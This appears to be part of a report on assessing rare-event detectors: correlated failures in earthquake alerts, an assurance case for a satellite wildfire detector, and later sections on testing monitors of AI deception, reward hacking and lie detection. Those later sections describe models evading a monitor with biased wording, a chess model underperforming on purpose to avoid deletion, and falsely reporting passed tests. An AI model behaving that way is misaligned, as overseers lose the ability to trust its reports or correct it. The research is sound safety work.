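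Even measuring every pair of detectors does not settle how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of fires and every pair jointly misses 1%, as independence predicts. All three might jointly miss anywhere from none to 1%, while independence would give 0.1%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found such a gap among 67 models. All of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. This result rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key or the grading would make every model appear to fail at once, so the true gap may be smaller.

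Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from pairing models from different developers, a common remedy for shared errors. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, this share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An organisation should therefore measure the joint errors of the pair it plans to use, since they are hard to predict from who developed the models.

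All of these studies used questions with known answers, and none tested detectors on rare disasters. They are good evidence against assuming that errors are independent, but the correlations they measured are not estimates for a wildfire or earthquake system.

### Five stations, one communications fault

On the morning of 4 December 2025, people as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. The event summary from ShakeAlert (2025) lists five stations behind the alert. According to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'*, officials at first said that at least four stations had detected ground motion, and considered sending a team to find the cause.

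The stations' agreement had a different explanation. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) reports that a communications malfunction between Reno and the data processing centres caused false readings from three stations. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and a fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that scientists traced the transmission problem to a faulty power system at one station and said the software should have discarded the bad data.

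Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate components fail together. Here, five apparent confirmations came from only three separate faults. If each fault had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present at a given moment, the chance of five independent faults coinciding would be 1 in 10^15. For three, it would be 1 in 10^9, which is a million times higher.

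ShakeAlert's earlier record did not reveal this weakness. KQED quotes a count of more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and Graff reports that this was the first mistaken one. A run of 170 correct alerts would have supported only the claim that fewer than about 2% are false, and one false alert in 171 is well within that limit. Anyone who had multiplied the failure rates of separate stations would have claimed a much lower rate.

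A similar fault could hide an earthquake, for example by cutting off data from several stations at once. Adding stations on the same communications link would protect against broken seismometers but not against a fault in the link itself.

### What evidence of independence to ask for

Five members of Congress asked USGS why several stations would report shaking when none had occurred (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). An assessor should ask developers a similar question before a failure, and start by listing everything the detectors share. For physical systems this includes power, communications, clocks and processing software. For learned detectors it also includes training data, labels, the underlying pretrained model and any step that filters cases before both detectors see them, because both will miss any event the filter wrongly removes.

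The assessor should then ask for event-by-event results from both detectors on the same events, with the conditions of each event. Separate recall figures cannot show whether the detectors miss the same events. If each detector misses 10% of fires, 100 fires should produce about one joint miss if the misses are independent and five if half the misses are shared. No joint misses in 100 fires would support a joint miss rate of at most 3%, which makes a rate of 5% implausible but does not establish a rate of 1%. Smaller fires can supply more data if the assessor accepts them as stand-ins.

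Developers can also cause faults on purpose. They can cut a communications link, send corrupted data from one station or add haze to the images, then record which detectors fail together. Theodoro recommends checking that the design meets the conditions for capture-recapture, because developers cannot detect a violation from the estimate alone.

Without evidence that the two detectors miss events independently, the only safe upper limit on their joint miss rate is the limit for the better detector alone. Evidence of independence can also go out of date. If an agency retrains its satellite model using the cameras' alarms as labels, the model may learn to miss the same fires as the cameras, and the agency would need to test the two together again.

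## Writing the argument down as an assurance case

An assurance case combines separate results, such as a count of the detector's misses, a recheck of the labels and a test alongside a second detector, into an argument for using the detector. Its author states what the detector must do and under which conditions, breaks this claim into smaller ones that evidence can support, and lists the argument's assumptions. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then look for the faulty step.

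### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Suppose the main claim is that a wildfire detector catches at least 95% of the fires within its operating scope. This claim depends on sub-claims: that 95% is the right target, that the test fires resemble future ones, that their labels are correct, and that the detector caught enough of them. Test results and records of expert reviews are the evidence. An assumption is a statement left unsupported within the case, such as that another team has correctly identified the hazards. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a different symbol for each kind of element.

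A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a case for a small drone. The claim is that the battery holds enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". The drone may still be safe, but a reading of full charge no longer proves it. The developers must add evidence that the monitor is calibrated, or weaken the claim.

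Gohar and colleagues searched 20 years of publications, added arguments of their own, and sorted the defeaters they found into seven categories, including logical fallacies, changes in operating conditions and weak evidence. Several of their drone examples have parallels in rare-event detection. One argument concludes that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault, much as someone might trust a detector because it caught all three fires in its region. Another predicts an eight-minute flight from two one-minute flights, which is like predicting performance in firestorms from small fires.

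### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), sets out a University of York method for building an assurance case for a learned component.

| Stage | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet, and in what environment |
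| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for performance and for robustness to changing conditions |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect separate data for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, choose one using the internal test data, and log the decisions |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen |
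| 6. Deployment | Build the model into the system and test it there |

Each stage produces one part of the argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a problem arises. At the verification stage, testers look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Under the guidance, they hide their data from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass those cases without fixing the wider weakness.

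Developers of learned systems often leave the requirement implicit in the data, so that a model learns what a fire is from pictures of fires and nobody writes a definition. One note warns that this is a serious problem for rare events such as safety incidents, because the developers must still show that they control the risk, and they need concrete requirements to test against. Writing down a target of 95% recall in firestorms helps by making clear what to test, but proving that the detector meets it still takes 59 firestorms without a miss. Where real examples are too dangerous or expensive to collect, the AMLAS guidance tells developers to add simulated or altered ones and to justify that these are realistic enough. That justification needs the same premises as any other argument from stand-in events.

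### What the wildfire detector had to do

In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) applied all six stages to a detector designed for a group of eight small satellites. They describe the result as the first fully developed safety case for a machine learning component. A neural network on each satellite marks the burning pixels in its images, and the satellite sends the location to the ground as a short text message. Thirty such alerts take 0.12 seconds to send, while 30 full images would take an eight-minute pass over the ground station. The case covers Oregon. The satellites had not yet flown with the detector when the paper appeared.

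The safety analysis identified two hazards, which are that the emergency services may miss a fire or respond to one that does not exist. These hazards lead to four requirements. The system must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures, and raise no more false alarms than the existing service. The three-hour limit depends mainly on orbits and communications, so the team left it out of the assurance case for the network.

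The existing service is NASA's Fire Information for Resource Management System (FIRMS), which reports fires from satellite data. Hawkins and colleagues took both numerical targets from it. They give its miss rate as 5% and its output as around 5,000 wildfire detections a month in the United States, of which about 52 are false. AMLAS allows targets based on an existing system, which is often the most practical choice.

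However, a miss rate of 5% holds only for large fires. Researchers compared MODIS, one of the instruments behind FIRMS, with much sharper images taken from the same satellite at the same moment. MODIS missed about 5% of the one-kilometre squares in which the sharper images showed fire in more than about 250 cells of 30 by 30 metres. It missed 86% of squares with a fire of any size. The new detector is supposed to catch 95% of fires that cover at least one such cell, which would be far better than the existing service. The target may well be sensible, but the case justifies it as merely matching current performance.

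The operating scope excludes night, deserts, the sea, fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres, and fires too weak to satisfy a standard rule for satellite images called the Schroeder conditions. Some of this is unavoidable, because daytime images can't show what burns at night. But the 95% recall applies only to fires within the scope. If 30% of Oregon's wildfires fell outside it at the time they needed detecting, 95% recall inside it would guarantee only 66.5% overall. The exclusions also conflict with the three-hour limit. A fire that starts at nine in the evening is out of scope until morning, and one that smoulders for four hours before it reaches 30 by 30 metres has already passed the limit when it comes into scope. The safety case for the full system therefore has to show that the system has another way to find these fires.

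Even the reduced scope contains 1,800 combinations of five land types, three fire sizes, two intensities, five levels of cloud, three times of day and four seasons. The team's data requirements called for samples of each combination, but the main internal test had only 1,000 images, too few to cover every combination even once. Proving 95% recall separately for each combination would take 106,200 fires.

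### Testing against labels made by a rule

The network was trained on *A Large-Scale Dataset for Active Fire Detection/Segmentation (Landsat-8)*, which covers South America in 2018, and the main internal test used 1,000 small tiles from the same dataset. The dataset's fire labels come from the Schroeder conditions, a fixed set of brightness tests. Hawkins and colleagues compared some of the labels with ordinary images, found few errors, and accepted them as normal for a large dataset.

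The network failed on 8 of the 1,000 tiles, and the paper concludes that it identified 99.2% of active fires. But recall depends on how many of the tiles contained fire, and the paper does not give that number. If half did, as in the full dataset, the miss rate is 1.6% instead of 0.8%. Measured recall is at least 95% if at least 160 tiles contained fire, and 286 would be enough to claim 95% recall with 95% confidence, so the missing number probably does not change the verdict.

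A bigger difficulty is that one large fire can fill dozens of tiles, so a miss rate per tile mostly reflects performance on large fires. The tiles are also not fully independent, because the dataset's makers cut the original images into patches that overlap by half, and the same piece of ground can appear in four of them. University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, the project's own account, describes the test set as independent of the development set. That is true only if the team separated the two sets by location, since a random split would put parts of the same fire in both.

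The internal test also recorded no false alarms, but its definition of a false alarm was lenient. The team scored each tile by the overlap between the network's mask and the label, which is the area that both mark divided by the area that either marks. It counted a false alarm only if the overlap for harmless pixels was below 0.99, a threshold it set after analysing the scores. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so in a tile with no fire the network could wrongly mark 23 pixels, or about two hectares, as burning without recording a false alarm, even though the detector's smallest target is one pixel.

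The most serious problem is that the Schroeder conditions define both the fires the network is required to find and the pixels labelled as fire. The test therefore measures how well the network, using three bands of light, reproduces the results of a rule that uses seven. If the rule overlooks a wildfire, the test does not count it as a fire, so it does not record a miss when the network overlooks it too.

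Such rules make mistakes. Other researchers trained networks on Landsat-8 images labelled by three such rules, then tested them against hand-drawn masks. The best combination had a recall of 92.4% and a precision of 87.2%, better than the rules themselves. These were different networks and images, but the result suggests how much a score can drop when the test labels come from a different source. The AMLAS guidance suggests addressing this with a bush-fire dataset in which at least three people agree on each label.

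### What the independent images revealed

For verification, people from another organisation collected new satellite images from five areas: New Zealand for temperate rainforest, North Dakota for farmland, Tokyo for cities, southern New England for industry and the Canadian prairies for grassland. They included images without fires and did not tell the developers which ones they were.

The network failed on every urban image, raising many false alarms on each. Hawkins and colleagues had noted that the rule might label intense heat in cities as fire. If it did, the network learned this error from its labels, and the internal test scored the error as correct. Outside the cities, the network failed on only one image, where it put the fire in the wrong place. The team could not explain why.

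The images fitted the operating scope poorly. The verification team chose fires that were either less than 30 metres long or more than 100. The scope excludes fires under 30 metres, and two of its three size classes, which together cover 30 to 90 metres, had no images. This may matter little, since a network that finds smaller and larger fires will probably find those in between. But the selection criteria also left out season and time of day, although the requirements cover both. The team located its fires by looking them up in FIRMS, so the test could not include fires that FIRMS had missed, or show whether the network misses them too.

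The team responded to the urban failures by recording that the detector is unsuitable for cities. That is the right conclusion, but a satellite crossing Oregon will still photograph Portland. The operator would have to suppress alerts from built-up areas, and so would miss some real fires at the edges of towns, where wildfires are especially dangerous.

### The integration test

Since the satellites were not in orbit, the team ran the network on the intended hardware and fed it Landsat images of Oregon as if a satellite were passing over. They planned to check the results against FIRMS, but the FIRMS satellites had passed at different times. The team instead inspected the images by eye, using a display that shows active fire as bright blue.

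Many pixels were a duller blue, and the team judged these in three ways. They resolved doubtful cases in the detector's favour for the "generous" judgement, against it for the "critical" one, and somewhere in between for the "moderate" one. The network made 921 detections in all. The percentages below are recalculated from the counts.

| Judgement | Misses | False alarms | Miss rate | Share of alarms that are false |
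|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Critical | 7 | 96 | 0.8% | 10.4% |

The paper gives the false alarm shares as 2.85% and 9.44% because its table adds the false alarms to the 921 detections, which already include them.

Even the critical judgement puts the miss rate well below 5%, but it is again unclear what one miss means. The team counted separate patches of fire-coloured pixels, and a single wildfire can contain many. The 921 detections equal almost a fifth of the number that FIRMS supposedly finds in the whole country in a month, which suggests that most were parts of a few large fires. If they came from 20 fires, and outcomes within a fire had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide about as much evidence as 92 independent events, which is only just enough to support a claim of 95% recall. The reviewers also looked at the same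 images as the network, so they could not see a fire hidden by cloud or thick smoke.

The false alarm result is weaker than the paper suggests. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the detector met the limit of 52 false alarms a month under the first two judgements and "marginally missed" it under the third. But the third count, 96, is 85% over the limit, and the counts can be compared with a monthly limit only if the test represents a month. The paper doesn't give the period that the simulated passes represent. If it is one day, the monthly totals would be about 810 under the moderate judgement and 2,880 under the critical one, though the real totals might be lower because the team chose some passes for their many fires. The limit is also national. If a tenth of the country's fires were in Oregon, a proportionate limit for the state would be about five a month.

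A fairer comparison uses the share of alarms that are false, which depends much less on the length of the test. That share is about 1% for FIRMS. For the new detector, it is almost three times as high under the moderate judgement and ten times as high under the critical one. The evidence therefore supports the false alarm requirement only if every doubtful pixel counts in the detector's favour.

Most people who work with rare events would still be pleased with a service in which nine out of ten alerts are real, and the designers attach a compressed image to each alert so that an expert can check it. The requirement may be the wrong one. Hawkins and colleagues explain that false alarms are dangerous because they divert firefighters or teach operators to ignore alerts. A limit based on how many false alerts Oregon's dispatchers can handle would address that danger directly.

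### Objections to assurance cases

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, and tend to look for evidence in its favour. Gohar and colleagues describe this confirmation bias as a known weakness and cite several aviation incidents that investigators have linked partly to flawed cases. The wildfire case is vulnerable too. Comparing a count from a test run with a monthly limit is an easy mistake to make when the result favours approval, and a reviewer whose job was to reject the case would probably have caught it.

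The usual remedy is to have somebody else attack the argument. The wildfire case is encouraging because images from an outside team exposed, in one round, a failure that the internal test had hidden. Reviewers can also search systematically for defeaters by asking what would make each claim and each piece of evidence worthless. Gohar and colleagues hope that their categories can serve as a checklist for this, but they warn that a list from past cases may overlook new risks and that the exercise can become superficial without a structured process. Their categories are based on only six safety arguments.

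Another objection is that a tree of claims does not show how confident to be in the top claim. Suppose the main claim needs ten sub-claims and the author is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%; if they are not, it could be as low as 50%. A reader who sees ten well-supported sub-claims may assume the chance is higher. The wildfire case reports error rates without confidence limits and gives no probability that its labels or scope are wrong.

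A measured error rate is not enough evidence by itself. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) points out that such a rate treats every test input as equally likely, while nobody knows how often the difficult conditions occur in the world. He recommends combining it with other kinds of evidence, such as targeted tests of the model's known weaknesses and proof that later processing steps catch its errors. The combined evidence makes the argument better but does not yield a single probability. Those writing the assurance case can still include confidence limits where the statistics allow and identify which premises rest on judgement.

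Critics also complain that authors can draw the scope to fit the evidence. Burton expects that for many applications no convincing argument will be possible until developers restrict the conditions of use. Such restrictions can be honest engineering, but a developer who keeps removing the conditions in which a detector fails will eventually be left with a scope in which it passes. The team excluded cities after the test. The exclusion is credible because the network failed on every urban image and there is a plausible cause. But the team already knew the network's results on the remaining images when it narrowed the claim, so testing the new claim properly would take new images. Authors should also estimate what share of real events each exclusion removes. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a recall of 95% applies to nearly all wildfires or half of them.

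Some of these weaknesses can be fixed after launch. Hawkins and colleagues plan to compare the satellites' detections with other fire data during operation and update the software where necessary. According to the University of York account, engineers may be able to send revised model weights into orbit. The comparison would reveal fires that the satellites missed but other services detected, while the image attached to each alert helps only with false alarms. But an update produces a new detector, and Hawkins and colleagues leave its effect on the safety case to future work.

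### Measuring wildfire detectors in use

Wildfire detectors already in use can provide evidence that simulated passes cannot, such as how long a real fire burns before anyone is told. For FIRMS, Hawkins and colleagues put the time from observation to report at three hours, and the time between satellite visits at 14 hours to two days. In the worst case, a visible fire therefore burns for 51 hours before the service reports it.

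Several western states now use AI with tower cameras that watch continuously for wildfires. *In Idaho’s remote landscapes, AI powered cameras keep watch for wildfires* (Paterson, 2026) describes dozens of linked cameras that serve as digital lookout towers. *Using AI to Detect Wildfires Faster* (Moye, 2026) reports that the power company PacifiCorp has invested in camera networks in Oregon while facing a class action over its role in four major fires in 2020. In California, the technology also helps pinpoint a new fire's coordinates, according to *AI technology helps firefighters detect wildfires before 911 calls* (WSOC-TV, 2026). A US wildfire official quoted in *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) values AI for helping to "separate noise from reality".

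Whether cameras detect a fire before the first 911 call is a sensible measure of speed, because emergency services log the time of each call, while the moment a fire started is often unknown. But it covers only the fires that the cameras detected. Suppose 400 fires start within view of a network in one season, and the cameras detect 340 of them, 300 before the first call. The operator can truthfully announce that its cameras were faster than the first call for 88% of the fires they detected, even though their recall is 85% and they were faster for only 75% of all 400 fires.

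To find the other 60 fires, the operator has to match its alarms, by place and time, with a list of fires that does not depend on the cameras. Dispatch records are the obvious choice, and satellite detections and surveys of burned ground can add fires that nobody reported. The operator should list fires that started out of the cameras' view separately, because they are not evidence about the model but still matter to the people who live there. For satellite detectors, the best check is a sharper image of the same ground taken at the same moment, which researchers used to check MODIS.

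One busy season could provide enough ordinary fires to determine whether a large network's recall on them is nearer 80% or 95%. *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires* (Tracy, 2026) reports that by early August 2026 the United States had seen more fires and more burned land than by the same point in any of the previous ten years.

The days that matter most will still be few. Callaway (2026), in *Inside the race to spot wildfires before they spiral out of control*, recalls the summer of 1910, when lightning and people started 1,736 small fires in the northwestern United States. Hurricane-force winds merged them into a three-million-acre fire that killed nearly 90 people. A network could have high recall over the whole season and still miss most of the fires that start on such a day, when smoke blocks the cameras' view. Operators should therefore report recall separately for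 days of extreme fire weather, even if the figure is based on only a handful of fires.

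## Finding test examples for monitors of AI behaviour

A burn scar can show, weeks later, that a wildfire detector missed a fire. Developers testing monitors of AI behaviour often have no such evidence, because whether an event occurred can depend on what an AI system believed or intended. They can produce thousands of test cases in an afternoon and still doubt whether any contains the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

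### What monitors read and what they look for

The monitored systems are mostly language models, many of them agents that run commands and edit files. A monitor can read the agent's actions and their results, the reasoning the model writes before it answers (its chain of thought), or its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The monitor is usually either a judge, which is another language model given written instructions, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations.

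Some target behaviours can be confirmed from the record. For example, anybody with the log and the list of permissions can check whether an agent deleted files without permission. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses a target of this kind. Its blind raters look for an action that has itself caused damage, unauthorised access or an irreversible bad outcome, and they don't have to know why the agent did it.

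Even visible target behaviours need careful definitions. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the work, in an order-processing task. One version of the monitor's instructions counts exactly two actions as manipulation: dropping assigned orders from the job, and marking an order complete before a required check. Another version counts any action that raises the visible score without real progress. This broader definition can cover tricks that nobody has listed, but somebody then has to judge what real progress is. A monitor that sees only the agent's final report may be unable to tell a manipulated result from an honest failure, so the study also tests monitors that see the complete log.

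Other targets depend on belief or intent. If an agent reports "all tests passed" after a test failed, a reviewer can prove from the log that the report is false, but may not be able to tell whether the agent was trying to mislead anybody. The detector instructions in *RH-Detect* (2026) list tampering with tests under the same heading as deliberate underperformance and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. A single recall figure for such a mixture might not reveal that a monitor catches nearly all the tampering but almost none of the deception.

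### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to give somebody a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Their premise is that testing such a detector requires cases that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, including some of strategic deception. To label a case, testers must know what the model believed and what it was trying to do. But reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs can all produce the same words as strategic deception, and testers often cannot rule them out in the existing test sets. Scores on those sets therefore don't establish whether a detector works on strategic deception.

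A stick insect fools predators by reflex, without planning to, and a dog that only wants to play may whine at the door because whining has worked before. To find out whether the dog is trying to mislead its owner, an experimenter could vary how sceptical the owner appears and see whether the dog changes its tactics. Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have learned a habit of harsh wording without any plan, and Smith and colleagues think the narrow training makes this more likely.

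Role-play affects many published test sets. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether models lie under pressure, and other researchers have reused its scenarios to test lie detectors. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are secure after a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and professional mask, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such instructions were likely to occur in real use, most rated them much less plausible than a sample of real ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious.

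Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A tester who asked Gemini its name in a neutral conversation and scored "I am Qwen" as a lie would probably be mislabelling a sincere answer.

A system has a belief, in the sense used here, to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. This works fairly well for an animal, because people know roughly what it wants and can then infer what it believes from its actions. With a language model, both the wants and the beliefs are uncertain, and the beliefs shift with the conversation.

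Doubtful labels can reverse a comparison between detectors. If 60 of 100 examples labelled as lies are role-play and 40 are strategic lies, a detector that catches all the strategic lies and none of the role-play scores 40%, while one that does the opposite scores 60%.

### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five remedies and find each useful but incomplete. The simplest is to ignore intent and look for statements that the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic lies, and a detector for them could be used on a model's answers under questioning. But testers still have to establish what the model believes, which raises the same three doubts. For example, a model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger phrase may believe that the answer is wrong, or may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

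Testers can also label examples using the model's chain of thought. If a model writes there that it intends to mislead the user, few people would dispute labelling the example deceptive. Smith and colleagues considered this method sound for the models of 2025, which had trouble carrying out complicated plans without writing them down. However, the method labels all unwritten deception as honest. A detector that finds only written plans would therefore get a perfect score but fail on any model that can plan without writing.

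Another idea is to train a known belief into a model and then train the model to lie about it. Ordinary fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, teaches a model what to say but may not change what it believes. Testers therefore still have to verify that the model holds the belief, as they would with any other model, and training it to lie makes this harder. Smith and colleagues see most promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender.

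Researchers could instead study agents doing ordinary work, where an agent's actions may contradict what it says. Those actions are better evidence of what the agent believes than conversation alone. But episodes that arise naturally have more competing explanations, and the models of 2025 may not have deceived anyone strategically in such settings.

The remaining option is to hope that detectors trained on simple lies will also catch strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can check whether this works, though they do not predict that it will fail. A developer would want some assurance before halting a deployment because of a detector's output.

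Some researchers who build lie detectors argue that testers can measure whether a model believes many plain factual statements, and that a detector that reveals when a model doubts its own claims would be valuable whatever the motive. The argument about measuring belief seems right for facts such as the capital of Honduras, which testers can ask about in many wordings and contexts. It is less convincing for a claim such as "I have no hidden goals", because developers lack an independent way to measure whether the model believes it.

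### Models trained to hide a belief

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested the idea of training a belief into a model. The researchers first surveyed seven families of publicly available models that others had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 models of their own, some of which assume that the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, such a model uses feminine word forms, but when asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning mentions the belief in both cases.

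To check that this was more than an automatic response, the team tested the models on new tasks that involved the belief only indirectly. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on a newer one. Models trained to do badly at mathematics in English reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as word puzzles.

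The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and one minus the false alarm rate, so guessing scores 0.50. The lies in the first column come from models that were simply told or encouraged to lie.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Lies by the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the activations when the model is asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
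| Classifier of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A judge that read the written reasoning scored much higher on the trained models, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which that reasoning showed the model's belief, so the test favoured this judge. They point out that any such test is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Testers can include only lies that some method can expose, so measured recall leaves out the cases that are hardest to find, just as it leaves out fires that no lookout reported.

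The detectors failed for different reasons. On ordinary models given written instructions to conceal the user's gender, the probe on the answer and the unrelated-questions detector already performed close to chance. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, so the training probably caused its later decline. A measured miss rate therefore depends heavily on how testers imitate deception.

The measured miss rate can also depend on a line of code. An earlier study of the first kind of probe had reported a recall of at least 96% at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the study's software set the alarm threshold from individual pieces of text instead of whole answers. With the threshold corrected, recall fell to 73.2%, so the miss rate was about 27% instead of at most 4%.

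Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one of several auditing tools, where a moderate signal is enough. They think current methods are far from supporting a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal", which is the kind of claim an assurance case would need.

### Lie detectors that failed on new kinds of lie

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid artificial lies by creating situations in which models lied without special training. In one of their 12 settings, a chess-playing model learns that its developers will delete it if its rating goes too high, then picks a worse move than it could find. Other settings involve flattery, false explanations and awkward questions to a company spokesman. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight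 families of models.

The basic procedure was to ask a model a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and mark a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. The original labels for flattery were especially poor because any switch towards the user's opinion counted as a lie, although models sometimes change their answers at random. In a related setting, where a model favours text presented as its own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

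The team then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. They report AUROC, the ranking score used earlier for sepsis models. Here it is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer, and guessing gives 0.50. Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it gives little direct information about recall at a tolerable number of false alarms. The last column gives an estimate of that recall, assuming that the scores of lies and of honest answers follow bell curves of equal width.

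| Detector | AUROC | Estimated recall at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before fine-tuning | 0.60 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned, lie types seen in training | 0.95 | 50% |
| Fine-tuned, unseen lie types | 0.70–0.75 | 6–9% |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model, with a simple question and no fine-tuning | 0.98–0.99 | 72–83% |

When tested on types of lie absent from their training data, the fine-tuned detectors barely beat the same models given a good prompt. Neither more training nor more varied training data closed the gap between seen and unseen types. Detectors trained on other lies were almost useless for detecting deliberate underperformance.

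Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, examples teach the model that a starred option is correct, and it then picks a wrong starred option and justifies the choice without mentioning the star. If the part of the process that writes the justification has no information about the star's effect, training cannot teach the model to confess. In support of this, models did better when asked whether *another* AI had lied in the same transcript. The other two explanations, which come from Smith and colleagues, are that some of the labelled lies may be reflexes and that some may be sincere statements by a model whose beliefs the scenario had changed.

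In each case, a detector could do well on familiar lies by learning their surface features, such as agreement with the user or denial of an ability. This fits the results, in which a detector trained on false denials of one ability also worked on underperformance at chess, while training on factual lies did not help with role-play. But the team did not test the three explanations against each other, and they have different consequences. If the labels are wrong, a good detector might fail this test. If the model cannot observe its own decisions, developers should use an outside monitor instead of self-reports.

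The large model Qwen3-235B could detect most of its own labelled lies without any training, so the failure was not one of lie detection in general. Some of these lies were easy to detect, though, because the instructions in the debate setting openly tell the model to lie. Hopkins and colleagues call this case trivial for a monitor that can see everything.

The scores are also suspiciously high for such uncertain labels. GPT-5, which reviewed the labels, agreed with a human annotator on 53 of 65 examples. If 18% of all labels were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.82. Scores of 0.95 or more therefore mean that either the labels are better than this small sample suggests or the detectors share their errors. Shared errors are plausible when one language model supplies the labels and another tries to match them.

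### When a judge knows the answer

A judge can also use its own knowledge to detect lies. In a lie-detection contest in July 2026, EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, relied mainly on a small judge that answered each question itself and then compared its answer with the suspect model's. This worked very well, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised the average AUROC only from 0.926 to 0.945.

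The group then tested how well a judge could detect lies using only its own knowledge. They collected 60 trivia questions that the suspect model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave all 120 the same reply, an apology for not knowing. The reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest, but nothing in its wording shows which. Three judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. A judge's own ability to answer the question predicted whether the reply was a lie even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from much of the same text, so if one can answer a question, another probably can too.

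This is a legitimate clue, but it limits what the contest result can support. A judge that relies on knowing the facts will get worse as the monitored model comes to know things that the judge does not. Chris Cundy of the research organisation FAR.AI made a similar point in the opening talk of a workshop described in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026). He said that checking a model's outputs with another model requires a trusted monitor at least as capable as the monitored model. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that reading a model's internal representations is more promising. But the probes used to do this have so far transferred poorly. EleutherAI tested five of them on a wide range of datasets, and each one gave lies lower scores than honest answers on at least one dataset.

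The choice of test set mattered more than most improvements to the detectors. The contest's standard judge had an average AUROC of 0.96 on one of the two validation sets and 0.56 on the other. EleutherAI also disputes what the labels mean. The contest counts any statement that the model believes to be false as a lie, even if it would deceive nobody. This includes a reply in which the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer as instructed, and then places the city in Luxembourg.

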